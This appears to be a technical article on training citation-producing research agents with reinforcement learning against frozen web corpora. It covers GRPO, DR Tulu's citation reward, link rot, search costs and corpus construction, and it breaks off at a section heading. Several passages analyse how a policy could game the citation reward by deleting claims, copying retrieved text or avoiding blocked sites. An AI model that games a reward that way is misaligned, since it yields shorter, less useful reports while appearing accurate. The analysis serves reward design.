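# Training research agents to cite accurately with frozen web data

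## How citation rewards work and which parts can be frozen

A research agent is a language model that answers a question by searching for sources, reading them and writing a report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer one under the name "deep research". *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines these agents as systems that plan and carry out multi-step investigations across the open web and a user's own files, and that search again as new evidence appears. A reader can check such a report only where its citations are accurate. An agent may cite a real page that does not support the sentence, or an identifier that no search returned.

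Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts, and developers can make accurate citation part of the score. Searching the live web during training is expensive, and it makes scores hard to reproduce because search results and pages change between runs. Some developers therefore train the agent on frozen data (a fixed document collection, recorded search results, or results that another model writes) and connect it to the live web only afterwards. How much of its accuracy the agent keeps on the live web is an open question.

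### The agent, its tools and the judge

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written examples and learns the format of a search call or citation well enough. Li and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning, unlike supervised fine-tuning, can teach a model to learn from failed tool calls and varying search results. Reinforcement learning also requires no example traces, only questions and a reliable way to score the outcome.

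*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) trains a fully open example, the eight-billion-parameter DR Tulu-8B, from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. At each step the model thinks, calls a tool, cites or answers. Its three tools are a web search that returns short snippets from the top results, a page reader that returns the text at a given web address, and a paper search that returns paragraphs from scientific articles. Each returned text has an identifier. In the final answer, the model wraps each claim in a tag containing the identifier of the text it cites, so a citation can point to a particular passage and not just to a website.

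Researchers call the model being trained the "policy" because it amounts to a rule for choosing the next action. A "rollout" is one complete attempt, from the question through the searches and page reads to the finished report. The texts those searches and page reads return, along with their identifiers, make up the "evidence store", which the trainer later uses to score the citations.

For a question with a short factual answer, a program can compare the answer with a reference. A long report has no reference text to match, so a second language model, the judge, reads it and returns scores. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), which rewards search agents for meeting criteria that their citations support, reports a manual check of its judge's verdicts on 164 such criteria from ten rollouts, in which 95.1 percent were correct. This is a small sample from one model, but DR Tulu's reports on a benchmark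 of scientific questions average about 36 citations, and an error rate near 5 percent would leave one or two wrong verdicts in each.

### Group-relative policy optimization

A score does not yet tell the trainer how to change the policy. Most of the systems described here use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) for that step, a method that comes, as *OR Else* (2026) records, from the DeepSeekMath paper on mathematical reasoning. The policy attempts the same question several times; Shao and colleagues used eight rollouts per question. The trainer scores every rollout and computes its advantage:

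advantage = (reward of the rollout − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update then makes the text of rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four rollouts earn 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. With a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of about 0.16, their advantages are roughly +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean instead, so it doesn't need to train that network.

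*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) gives the full objective, which also keeps each update small. The trainer divides the probability of a rollout under the current policy by its probability under the slightly older policy that produced it, and gives no credit for pushing that ratio beyond a narrow band around 1. The objective also includes a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a frozen copy of its starting point. Shao and colleagues gave this penalty a weight of 0.001 and excluded text returned by the tools from the update, so the policy learns only from what it wrote.

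Plain GRPO applies one advantage to every token of a rollout. If a report has nineteen sound citations and one false one, a high total reward reinforces the false citation along with the rest. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tried to fix this by dividing the reward among named skills, including grounding claims, and concentrating each share around the step that decided it. This helped a lot in a simulated science laboratory. On the paper's long-form research task, it raised the best validation reward by 0.7 percent, with a margin of error of 1.7, so there is no evidence yet that it helps research agents.

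If all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question, however wrong the reports were. If the rewards are nearly equal, dividing by the group's standard deviation can make small random differences steer training as strongly as real differences in quality. Suppose eight reports are equally good, but the judge happens to score one higher and gives the other seven identical scores. That report gets an advantage of √7, about 2.65, whether the gap is 0.2 or 0.002, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the gap. *Long-MDR* (2026) therefore only subtracts a mean, since its judge gives slightly different scores when it grades the same answer again.

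### The DR Tulu citation reward

Shao and colleagues compute the citation reward from the question, the finished report and the evidence store. The procedure splits the report into claims and lists any identifiers that each claim cites. It then computes the share of distinct identifiers in the report that resolve, meaning that the store holds a text under that identifier. A report with no citations gets zero for this part of the reward.

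The judge then scores each claim for recall and precision. For a claim with citations, it reads the cited texts joined together and rates how well they support the claim. Full support gives a recall of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. For a claim without citations, the judge decides whether the claim needs one; recall is 0 if it does and 1 if it does not. Precision is 1 if the joined texts are relevant to the claim and 0 if they are irrelevant, and an uncited claim automatically gets 1. The two numbers combine into an F1 score for the claim:

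F1 = 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision), or 0 if both are 0

The citation reward is a weighted sum:

citation reward = 0.6 × mean F1 over all claims + 0.4 × share of identifiers that resolve

In an invented example of the arithmetic, a report on a tram line makes four claims. Two of them cite one identifier each, both of which resolve, and the other two have no citation.

| Claim | Citation | Recall | Precision | F1 |
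|---|---|---|---|---|
| The line opened in 1998. | The cited text gives the year. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It came in under budget and carries 40,000 people a day. | The cited text confirms only the passengers. | 0.5 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Ridership fell by a fifth in 2020. | None, and the claim needs one. | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Trams run on rails. | None, and the claim needs none. | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mean F1 is 2.667 ÷ 4, or 0.667. The reward is 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.80.

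Half of that 0.80 comes from the identifiers, so a report whose citations all resolve but support nothing would still get at least 0.40. This matters less under GRPO than it seems to, because the trainer subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes any constant that every rollout in the group receives. Once the policy has stopped inventing identifiers, citation rewards within a group differ only because of F1.

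The policy could raise the example report's reward to 0.95 by citing a source that fully supports the ridership claim, or to 0.93 by deleting the claim, which requires no searching. Citing a made-up identifier would lower the reward to 0.67, since only two of the three identifiers would then resolve. The citation reward alone therefore favours short, cautious reports, so other parts of the total reward must reward content. DR Tulu does this with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for each question that the judge checks one by one. Shao and colleagues also used rubrics to discourage the policy from copying retrieved text word for word to raise precision.

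This formula measures precision only loosely. The judge gives one verdict on the joined texts, so a claim with one good source and four useless ones can still get full marks. The formula also doesn't measure truth, since a mistaken source can fully support a mistaken claim.

A single verdict can change the reward substantially in a short report. The reward would have been 0.85 if the judge had rated the second claim fully supported, and 0.70 if it had found no support. In general, one verdict can shift the citation reward by up to 0.6 divided by the number of claims.

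Before DR Tulu, OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) already rewarded answers supported by quotations saved from their sources, using a reward model trained on human preferences. Terzolo and colleagues have since reused DR Tulu's weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The resulting citation reward has a weight of 0.1 in the total, alongside 0.7 for the rubric and 0.1 each for format and the number of searches. They can also switch off the F1 part, which leaves only the check on identifiers. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also adapts the DR Tulu formula and gives citations a weight of 0.2. These weights also reduce the effect of noise from a single verdict. In the scheme of Terzolo and colleagues, a swing of 0.15 in the citation reward moves the total by 0.015, though the division in GRPO can magnify this if the group's other scores are close together.

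### The parts that can be frozen

Nothing in the formula requires a search. Anyone who has kept the question, the report, the evidence store and the judge can compute the citation reward again a year later. Live search does its work earlier, when it determines which texts the policy gets to read and cite. Developers can hold five parts of the set-up still:

- The documents. Zhu and colleagues let the agent search only local copies of Wikipedia and of OpenScholar, a collection of scientific papers, during training. They had built the training questions from the same two collections.
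- The ranking. An unchanged collection can still return different results if the search software changes. For a task with questions about Wikipedia, Terzolo and colleagues use one retrieval model and one index and return five passages by default, so that a repeated query should bring back the same passages in the same order.
- The fetched text. The policy reads an extract of a page, and the extract depends on the software that makes it. Terzolo and colleagues cut web pages at 20,000 characters by default. Shao and colleagues cut pages short during training but had a model summarize long ones during evaluation, so the same page could give the policy different evidence in the two settings.
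- The questions and the criteria that go with them. Zhu and colleagues fixed 9,064 pairs of question and rubric before training. Shao and colleagues kept their questions but had a model write new criteria at every step, by contrasting the latest rollouts. The same DR Tulu report could therefore earn a different rubric score later in the run, while its citation reward, which uses no rubric, would stay put.
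- The judge. Shao and colleagues named a dated version of GPT-4.1-mini, which OpenAI hosts and can withdraw. Zhu and colleagues scored their rubrics with a Qwen model whose weights anyone can download and keep. The text that the judge gets to see is a further choice, and it needs fixing too.

Partial freezing is common. Li and colleagues note that training pipelines fix their retrieval settings and cap the number of steps to compare methods fairly. But if the search engine is live, the documents and their ranking can still change.

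The policy cannot be frozen. It chooses words partly at random, so eight attempts at one question differ, and every update changes the queries it is likely to write. Two training runs on the same frozen data will therefore diverge, even though a given report with a given evidence store can get the same reward in both. The training setup must also return some kind of answer to each new query, and a log of one earlier run will not contain all of those answers.

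Developers have three substitutes for live search. A fixed corpus is a collection of documents that does not change during training, such as a Wikipedia dump or a snapshot of a web crawl. The agent searches it with local software. A fetch cache stores search results and pages and returns them when the agent repeats a request. Simulated search replaces results from real sources with ones that a language model has written or that come from a constructed world.

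## What live search does to the reward and the budget

An agent that repeats a live search may get different evidence, which can raise or lower its reward for reasons unrelated to the policy. Live search also adds a fee and a delay to every rollout.

### What varies between identical requests

In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same agents on the same questions with live search and with saved pages, then traced several failures step by step. The questions come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of how well models use tools.

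One question asks for the spouse of the mayor of a champion fighter's hometown. The reference answer is based on the fighter, Jon Jones, being from Rochester, New York. The top live search result was about Endicott, his birthplace. The agent looked up Endicott's mayor, searched several times for the mayor's spouse and gave up. Each step was reasonable given the results the agent saw.

Snippets can also be out of date. Another question is who was China's richest billionaire in April 2025 according to Forbes, and the reference answer is Zhang Yiming, a co-founder of ByteDance. The live search returned a Wikipedia snippet based on an older ranking that put Zhong Shanshan first, so the agent named him. Under a citation reward like DR Tulu's, that answer would get full marks because the snippet supports it.

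The agent answered correctly with saved pages, but the record it read describes Zhang as moving up to second place on a wealth ranking. A careful judge shouldn't accept that as support for calling him the richest. A frozen page can lead the agent to the expected answer and still be poor evidence for it.

Websites cause other problems. Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016), in *Scholarly Context Adrift*, call the disappearance of pages "link rot" and changes to the text at the same address "content drift". A site can also keep a page intact but block software from reading it. One UniACE question depends on who currently runs Worth School in England, and the school's site refused every request from the agent with a 403 error. The saved copies let the agent tell the headmaster from his announced successor. Timeouts also leave the agent without a page, although a retry may succeed.

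The page extractor can add clutter too. When the agent opened the Wikipedia article on Da Hong Pao tea, the extractor returned about 13,000 characters, beginning with menus and links. If a pipeline cuts pages at a fixed length, a longer menu can push the supporting sentence past the cut. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with a fixed document collection, kept only the first 512 tokens of each document. For 13.5 percent of the questions, the cut removed the answer from every document that had contained it.

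A trainer can see a refused request in the log and either discard the rollout or repeat the request. But a stale snippet or a changed ranking produces no error message, so the trainer will treat the result as the policy's mistake.

Zhu, Li and colleagues also compared overall scores for four combinations of model and benchmark, and all four were higher with saved pages than with live search. Qwen3-30B-A3B rose from 24.5 to 59.0 percent on the web questions, and GPT-4o-mini rose from 30.6 to 68.3 percent on a set of research tasks. The other two gained about 7 points each. These gaps overstate the harm from live search because the saved collections included the benchmarks' own reference sources, with the clutter removed. The scores also measure task success rather than citation accuracy.

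### How quickly pages disappear and change

The largest studies of link loss measure it over years. For the Pew Research Center study *When Online Content Disappears*, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) sampled almost a million pages that the nonprofit archive Common Crawl had collected between 2013 and 2023. When they tried to open the pages in October 2023, a quarter were gone. Sixteen percent of the sample were missing from sites that still worked, and the other 9 percent were on sites that had disappeared entirely.

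Older pages were more likely to be missing: 38 percent of those collected in 2013, 22 percent of those from 2021 and 8 percent of those from 2023. The researchers used crawls from March and April where they could, so about one in twelve of the 2023 pages disappeared within roughly half a year. At that rate, a DR Tulu report with 36 citations would have about three dead links after six months.

That estimate could be wrong in either direction. A random page from a crawl may be less durable than one that ranks highly in a search. Chapekis and colleagues found that only 5 percent of the outgoing links on news pages and 11 percent of the reference links on Wikipedia were dead. But they counted a page as lost only if the server gave no valid response or returned one of nine error codes. They left out 403 because a site that blocks automated visitors may still serve people. An agent in training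 is an automated visitor, so it would fail to open more pages than the study counts as lost.

Jones and colleagues measured changes in content as well as link loss. They started with about a million web references in scientific articles published from 1997 to 2012. To establish what each author had cited, they looked for archived copies from just before and just after publication, and kept a reference only if the two copies had matching text. That left 313,591 references, of which 21.4 percent returned no live content in August 2015. Of the 241,091 pages whose text they could still compare, about 76 percent had changed.

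A page counted as unchanged only if it got the maximum score on four measures of text similarity, so even a new menu item could make it count as changed. The 76 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that all of those pages had stopped supporting the articles that cited them. On the other hand, the requirement for two matching copies favoured stable pages, so a more typical sample might have changed even more.

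Training usually takes days or weeks, and pages change much less in that time than they do over a year. Jones and colleagues summarize an earlier study by Adar and colleagues, who tracked the structural elements of pages. The median share of elements that survived was 98 percent after one day, 95 percent after a week and 63 percent after five weeks, but only 11 percent after a year. Gradual decay is therefore mainly a problem for anyone who wants to repeat a run later. Within a single run, blocks, timeouts and changes in ranking probably matter more, although none of these studies measured how often they occur.

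UniACE gives a figure that seems to show much faster decay. Zhu, Li and colleagues write that many of the 1,266 difficult fact-finding questions in OpenAI's BrowseComp had become unsolvable because links had expired or pages had changed. They reused saved evidence for 830 questions and treated the other 436, or 34 percent, as broken.

Chen and colleagues, who selected the 830, give different reasons for dropping the rest. OpenAI published BrowseComp without links to supporting pages, so Chen and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 model to find evidence for each answer. They dropped 124 questions because o3 returned no usable evidence, and another 137 because they couldn't download at least one of the links it gave, some of which it had made up. The remaining 175 failed a check by human annotators, usually because the annotators couldn't find enough evidence in the time they had. Expired pages may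 have caused some of these failures, but neither paper reports how many, so the 34 percent figure is not a rate of link loss.

### How a failed page changes the reward

A page failure can change a finished report's reward, depending on what the judge reads. DR Tulu's judge reads the text saved during the rollout, so later changes to the page don't affect the score. Two rollouts of the same question can still get different evidence, because a site may serve one request and refuse the next. If the rollout that was refused scores lower, the difference partly reflects how the policy handled the failure, since it could have looked for another source or left the claim out.

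A judge can instead reopen the cited link when it scores the report. This tests whether a reader could follow the citation today, which saved text cannot show, but the same report can earn different rewards when scored at different times.

Take the four-claim report on the tram line, which earned 0.80. Suppose four rollouts produce equally good versions of it with the same sources. The judge scores three of them without trouble. When it scores the last one, the site with the opening date returns an error page. The first claim now has a recall of 0, a precision of 0 and an F1 of 0, and the mean F1 falls from 0.667 to 0.417:

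citation reward = 0.6 × 0.417 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.65

This assumes that the identifier still counts as resolved, because the rollout retrieved a text under it. If the trainer also treats the identifier as broken, only one of the two resolves and the reward drops to 0.45.

The group's rewards are now 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.65, with a mean of 0.7625 and a standard deviation of about 0.065. GRPO gives the first three reports an advantage of +0.58 and the last one −1.73, although the policy did equally well in all four. If the rollouts were identical, these updates would cancel because the advantages sum to zero. Real rollouts differ in their queries and phrasing, so the update discourages whatever was distinctive about the unlucky one.

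The last report would have the same advantage of −1.73 if its reward were 0.45. With mean subtraction alone, as in *Long-MDR*, its advantage would be −0.11 for a reward of 0.65 and −0.26 for 0.45.

Long reports give the judge more chances to hit a bad page. If each of a report's 36 links independently has a 1 percent chance of failing, about 30 percent of reports would have at least one failure. At 5 percent, about 84 percent would. Each failure lowers a long report's reward less than a short one's, but GRPO can magnify the loss.

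This arguably doesn't matter much if failures are random, because they hit different reports in different groups and their effects should largely average out over thousands of groups. Training would be slower and noisier but would still move in roughly the right direction.

The averaging is incomplete, however, because a failed page can only hurt a claim that cites one. In the tram example, a good source for the ridership claim raised the reward to 0.95, and deleting the claim raised it to 0.93. If every cited page has a probability *q* of failing when the judge opens it, the expected rewards are:

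- 0.95 − 0.40*q* for citing a good source
- 0.93 − 0.33*q* for deleting the claim

Without rounding, the two are equal when *q* is 25 percent. Above that rate, the policy gets more reward by removing the claim than by supporting it, even though the failures are random.

Particular sites can easily have failure rates above 25 percent, although that would be a very high rate across all pages. In another attempt at the billionaire question, the agent had to open pages because the search returned no snippets. Every page it tried on the main Forbes site returned a 403. It then opened a Coin Edition article that named Changpeng Zhao as the richest Chinese person, and it gave his name when it ran out of steps. A judge who reopened the links under the same conditions would have given no credit for a citation to Forbes but could have given full marks for one to Coin Edition.

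If a site always blocks the judge, more training does not average out the error, because every group that includes the site pushes the policy towards sites that allow automated visitors. Some of that preference is useful, because an agent shouldn't cite a page it couldn't read. But a reader with an ordinary browser may be able to open the blocked page, and it may be the better source.

### The search bill and the wait

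The cost of searching is a simple product:

search bill = number of rollouts × searches per rollout × price per search

One pass through DEEPRUBRIC's 9,064 questions, with the eight rollouts per question that Shao and colleagues used, takes 72,512 rollouts. The number of searches per rollout depends on the policy and the questions. On BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues recorded averages from about 9 searches per question for GPT-4.1 to about 26 for o3. Those figures are only a rough guide to training because they come from tests on very hard questions.

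The table uses round prices per 1,000 searches, which a developer can replace with a provider's current rate. The last column shows the minimum time needed if the provider allows ten searches per second.

| Searches per rollout | Searches in one pass | At $1 per 1,000 | At $5 per 1,000 | At $10 per 1,000 | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 725,120 | $725 | $3,626 | $7,251 | 20 hours |
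| 25 | 1,812,800 | $1,813 | $9,064 | $18,128 | 50 hours |

Page reads and retries cost extra if the provider charges for them. Each additional pass costs the same again, as does each new run to compare a different reward or setting. At the low end, a single pass costs little, so saving money would be a weak reason to give up live search, but it becomes a stronger reason for a team that plans dozens of runs.

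Rate limits can matter more than price. If the trainer starts 256 rollouts together and each immediately sends a search, a limit of ten searches per second makes the last rollout wait about 25 seconds for its first result. Some services allow far less traffic. Jones and colleagues found when collecting archived pages that the archive WebCite had a very low daily limit, which also seemed to vary.

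Rate limits can also distort the reward. If the service rejects requests above its limit, a rollout that searches often will have more requests rejected than one that searches rarely. The policy may learn to search less simply because the trainer was running too many rollouts at once.

Even without a limit, live requests take time. In the comparison by Zhu, Li and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 42.8 seconds per web question with live search and 1.7 seconds with saved pages, though it took 4.3 steps in both settings. Waiting for websites explains only part of the gap, because the live tools also gave the model more than seven times as much text to process. Gemini-2.5-Flash took about twice as long with live search. GPT-4o-mini, however, was slightly faster with live search on the research tasks.

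A few slow requests can also delay training even when the average request is fast. GRPO needs the rewards of the whole group before it can compute an advantage, so seven finished rollouts may have to wait for the eighth. Suppose each of eight rollouts makes ten searches, and one search in a hundred hangs until a 30-second timeout. About 55 percent of groups will contain at least one timeout. If the trainer waits for 32 groups before each update, almost every update will be delayed.

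Developers can reduce this waiting by letting some rollouts continue while the trainer updates the policy on others. According to StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), Moonshot AI's Kimi-Researcher uses such asynchronous rollouts, and another system, DeepResearcher, trained with GRPO on the real web, so live training is possible. With asynchronous training, however, a slow rollout may come from an older version of the policy by the time the trainer uses it.

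### A replay test

Before deciding what to freeze, a developer can measure how much live search varies by repeating a fixed set of requests and comparing the responses. A few hundred queries and links from the policy's own logs would be a sensible start, since an agent words its queries differently from a person. The developer sends each request twice within a few minutes, then again after a day, a week and a month. The immediate repeat shows how much the service itself varies, because the web has had almost no time to change.

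| What to compare | Measure | Likely cause of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Result lists for the same query | Links in both lists ÷ distinct links in either list | Ranking or index |
| Responses from the same link | Share of attempts that return a readable page, listed by site | Dead link, block or timeout |
| Text from the same link | Similarity of the two extracts | Page content or extractor |
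| Citation reward of the same report | Size of the change in reward | Any of the above, or the judge |

If two lists of five results share four links, they contain six distinct links between them, so their overlap is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. The developer should also record the order of the results, because an agent may open only the top one or two. The developer can tell a changed page from a changed extractor by saving the raw page each time and running the same version of the extractor on every copy.

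The four similarity measures that Jones and colleagues used would work for comparing the texts, but they can't show whether a page still supports a claim. In their example, "birds eat cats" and "cats eat birds" get a perfect score on three of the four measures. The test therefore has to include the reward. In a set of finished reports, the developer replaces the saved text behind each citation with the newly fetched text and has the same version of the judge score the reports again. Scoring the original text twice shows how much of the change comes from the judge alone.

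The reports should include all the rollouts for each question, because GRPO learns from differences within a group. The most useful result is how often an advantage changes sign when only the fetched text changes. The list of failures by site helps separate random noise from bias. A site that fails once in twenty attempts mostly adds noise, while one that fails every time will steer the policy away from its pages.

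The developer can also use these results to decide how much to freeze. If the result lists agree but the pages often fail or change, storing the fetched pages may be enough. If the lists differ, the developer needs to freeze the ranking too. If the rewards vary no more than they do when the judge scores the same text twice, freezing the search results will do little to make the reward more consistent, so whether to freeze them depends on cost and speed.

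## Building a fixed corpus to train against

A developer can replace the web with locally stored documents so that a repeated query returns the same results. Early citation research used a simple version of this method. For the ALCE benchmark in 2023, Gao and colleagues gave models questions and passages from fixed collections, including a Wikipedia snapshot, and measured the recall and precision of the citations in the answers. In 2024, Huang and colleagues trained a model on such passages with separate rewards for correctness, citation recall and citation precision.

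Those passages came with the question, so the models never had to search. Because a research agent writes its own queries, its corpus has to hold the evidence for every training question, plus enough other material to make that evidence hard to find.

### Choosing the documents

Many developers use Wikipedia as the corpus. *Search-R1* (2025), which trains a model to search with reinforcement learning, uses a dump from 2018 and returns three passages per query. *R²-Searcher* (2026) uses the same 2018 dump, and *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) uses a 2019 version split into more than 29 million chunks of 100 words. Keeping an old dump makes new results easier to compare with earlier ones. But a recent model has learned many facts from after 2018, and no page in the dump can support them.

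For scientific topics, Zhu and colleagues added OpenScholar. Web crawls cover more subjects, and *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) offers a free search service over two of them. One is the English part of ClueWeb22-B, which has about 87 million pages from 2022, mostly from heavily visited sites. The other is a FineWeb snapshot, which has over 180 million documents from December 2024 but is noisier. Ning and colleagues built the service for evaluation, and found that research systems scored about as well with it as with commercial search. They also published the code for running it locally, so a trainer could use the same set-up.

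*CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a still larger collection, ClimbMix, which has 553 million documents that NVIDIA assembled for training language models. Even a collection that large can lack the evidence for a particular question, so some developers add that evidence themselves.

### Adding evidence and misleading near-matches

In *OpenResearcher*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) started with about 6,000 difficult questions with known answers. They searched the live web once for each, using the question and answer together as the query. After cleaning the results, they had about 10,000 "gold" documents, which they mixed into 15 million from FineWeb. All later searches ran offline.

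An open model, GPT-OSS-120B, then attempted the questions without seeing the answers. It could search the corpus, open a document and find an exact phrase in it. Li, Jiang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train Nemotron-3-Nano, a 30-billion-parameter model, on about 55,000 of GPT-OSS-120B's successful attempts. OpenResearcher is therefore not a reinforcement learning result, although its corpus could be used for reinforcement learning.

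After fine-tuning, Nemotron-3-Nano's score on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 20.8 to 54.8 percent. With live search, its score rose from 10.6 to 26.3 percent on the original BrowseComp, from 50.5 to 64.1 percent on GAIA, and from 55.0 to 65.0 percent on xbench-DeepSearch. GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch are also sets of research questions with short answers.

BrowseComp-Plus contains 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. If the model had kept its offline accuracy on those 830 and missed all the others, it would have scored about 36 percent on BrowseComp. It actually scored about ten points lower, so either some of its ability did not transfer to live search or live search returned less of the evidence.

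Li, Jiang and colleagues also tried leaving the gold documents out of the corpus. GPT-OSS-120B then found a gold document in 1.7 percent of attempts, down from 29.5 percent, but its accuracy fell only from 56.9 to 43.8 percent. Most of its remaining correct answers must have come from other pages or from memory, and a filter for correct answers would have kept them. A model fine-tuned on these attempts scored 6.4 percent on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 54.8 percent for the complete corpus. Some of that drop may be due to fewer attempts, because the 54.8 percent matches the score of the main model, whose data came from 16 attempts per question, while this comparison used four.

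A corpus with only the right pages would make the task too easy. The agent could learn to assume that any page on the topic supports the claim, because during training it usually would. The corpus therefore also needs near-matches, which are pages on the topic that don't support the claim. For a question about when a tram line opened, a near-match might give the planned opening date or the opening date of another line in the same city.

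Chen and colleagues collected near-matches for BrowseComp-Plus by having GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries and taking up to 100 Google results for each query. The final 100,195 documents include an average of 76 near-matches and six evidence documents per question. Some near-matches may contain valid evidence that nobody labelled. The missing labels would distort a reward based on a list of approved documents, but not DR Tulu's citation reward, because its judge reads whatever text the policy cites.

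Chen and colleagues also had 14 students check the evidence, which took over 400 hours for 1,005 questions, or about 24 minutes each. At that rate, checking 9,000 training questions would take about 3,600 hours, so builders of training corpora usually leave most of the checking to language models.

*LiteResearcher* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) expands the corpus along with the questions. A language model reads a page from Wikipedia or BBC News and writes questions with short factual answers. The developers then delete that page from the corpus, so the agent has to find the answer elsewhere. Another model removes questions that are vague, too easy or impossible to check. The developers run a live search for each remaining question and add related pages to the corpus. The resulting corpus has about 32 million pages from more than a million domains.

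Deleting the original page makes the search more realistic, but the answer might not appear on any other page in the corpus. Before each stage of training, Li, Qu and colleagues have the model attempt every question eight times and keep only the questions it gets right one to seven times. This removes most unanswerable questions, except those the model sometimes answers from memory.

Li, Qu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model with GRPO entirely on this corpus and tested it with live search. Its GAIA score rose from 55.6 percent after supervised fine-tuning to 71.3 percent after reinforcement learning, and it scored 78.0 percent on xbench-DeepSearch. Neither benchmark measures citations. AgentCPM-Explore, a model of the same size trained on the live web, scored 63.9 and 70.0 percent on the same benchmarks. The researchers conclude that local training can match or exceed live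 training, but the two models also differed in their training data and methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search environment.

| Corpus | Date | Size | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* | 2019 | Over 29 million chunks | Whatever Wikipedia contained |
| ClueWeb22-B, English part | 2022 | About 87 million pages | Whatever the crawl contained |
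| FineWeb in DeepResearchGym | Late 2024 | Over 180 million documents | Whatever the crawl contained |
| ClimbMix | Released in 2025 | 553 million documents | Whatever the collection contained |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Released in 2025 | 100,195 documents | Pages found for each question and checked by people |
| OpenResearcher | Crawls from 2013 to 2024, plus newer pages | 15 million documents, plus 10,000 | One live search per question |
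| LiteResearcher | Released in 2026 | About 32 million pages | Live searches for each question |

### Identifiers, index and retriever

Every document needs an identifier that always leads to the same text. A developer can calculate it from the text, using a hash function that gives a different result if any character changes. A web address alone is not enough, because copies of a page from different dates can differ. A position in a file is not enough either, because the same position can hold different documents in, for example, the original and shuffled releases of ClimbMix. If the agent cites passages, the identifier also has to record where the passage starts and ends.

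The corpus may hold several copies of one article. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues keep them all but group the duplicates, so an agent gets credit for finding any copy. Without these groups, a coverage check could mark a document as missing when the corpus has it under another identifier.

The index determines which of these documents the agent is likely to see. BM25, an older method, ranks documents by the words they share with the query, while embedding retrieval represents texts as vectors and returns the documents closest to the query. In Chen and colleagues' tests on BrowseComp-Plus, replacing BM25 with the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9 to 70.1 percent and GPT-4.1's from 14.6 to 35.4 percent. The documents were the same in both cases, so an agent can fail to find evidence that is in the corpus.

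Exact vector search is slow on a large corpus, so many systems use an approximate method that examines only some of the candidates. In DeepResearchGym, raising the size of the candidate list from 100 to 500 increased the share of true top ten results found from 90.0 to 95.4 percent. The record of a training run should therefore include the index file, the exact version of the embedding model, the search settings, the passage length and the number of results. Running a few hundred saved queries before and after training will show whether they still return the same lists of result identifiers.

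The corpus should also store full documents. When Li, Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B only search snippets on BrowseComp-Plus, it answered 43.9 percent of the questions. It reached 56.4 percent when it could open documents and 62.2 percent when it could also search within them.

Storing and serving a fixed corpus takes hardware. The BM25 index for ClimbMix fills 559 gigabytes. Li, Qu and colleagues represent each page with a single vector because splitting pages into chunks would make their index about ten times larger. Their searches take about 0.15 seconds. During training, the agent made 73.2 million searches and page reads, which they estimate would have cost between $59,000 and $243,000 from commercial services. They list the local cost as zero, which excludes the cost of the machines. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) used eight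 H200 graphics processors just to serve a Wikipedia corpus, as many as they used to train the model.

### Measuring coverage before training

Coverage is the share of training questions whose evidence is in the corpus:

coverage = questions with all their evidence in the corpus ÷ all training questions

If the questions come with a list of supporting documents, a program can look up each document in the corpus. Zhao and colleagues did this for the 2018 Wikipedia dump and 9,000 training questions that each need facts from more than one article. The dump lacked evidence for 3,321 of the questions, so it covered only 63 percent of them.

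Without a list of the evidence, someone has to search for it, and a strict search can reject most questions. *CORE* (2026) describes a project to move BrowseComp-Plus onto ClimbMix. The project splits each question into reasoning steps and keeps the question only if an automatic check, an independent agent and a human reviewer all agree that ClimbMix supports every step. Only 57 of the 830 questions (6.9 percent) passed, even though ClimbMix has about 5,500 times as many documents as BrowseComp-Plus.

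That 6.9 percent depends on more than coverage. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, who ran the project, later released a version with 80 of the questions, but they reached 80 partly by allowing changes to the questions, and only 37 kept their original wording. Their process also rejects a question if another answer might fit, which can happen even when all the evidence is present. And because they searched with BM25, they may have missed documents that use different words from the query.

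Low coverage is still plausible for questions like these, because one missing fact makes a question unanswerable. If a question needs six facts and the corpus has a 65 percent chance of containing each one independently, the chance that it contains all six is about 7.5 percent. Research reports contain many more claims than that. For a citation reward, measuring coverage per claim or per criterion is more useful, since a report can receive part of the reward without complete evidence.

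A developer should also test what the model can answer without searching. On the 80 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 52.5 percent from memory and 85.0 percent with search. A much smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, answered 5.0 percent from memory and 16.3 percent with search. On questions from HotpotQA, an older set based on Wikipedia, the small model answered 27.5 percent from memory, so a correct answer to one of those questions is weak evidence that the model found anything in the corpus.

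### Repairing the 2018 Wikipedia corpus

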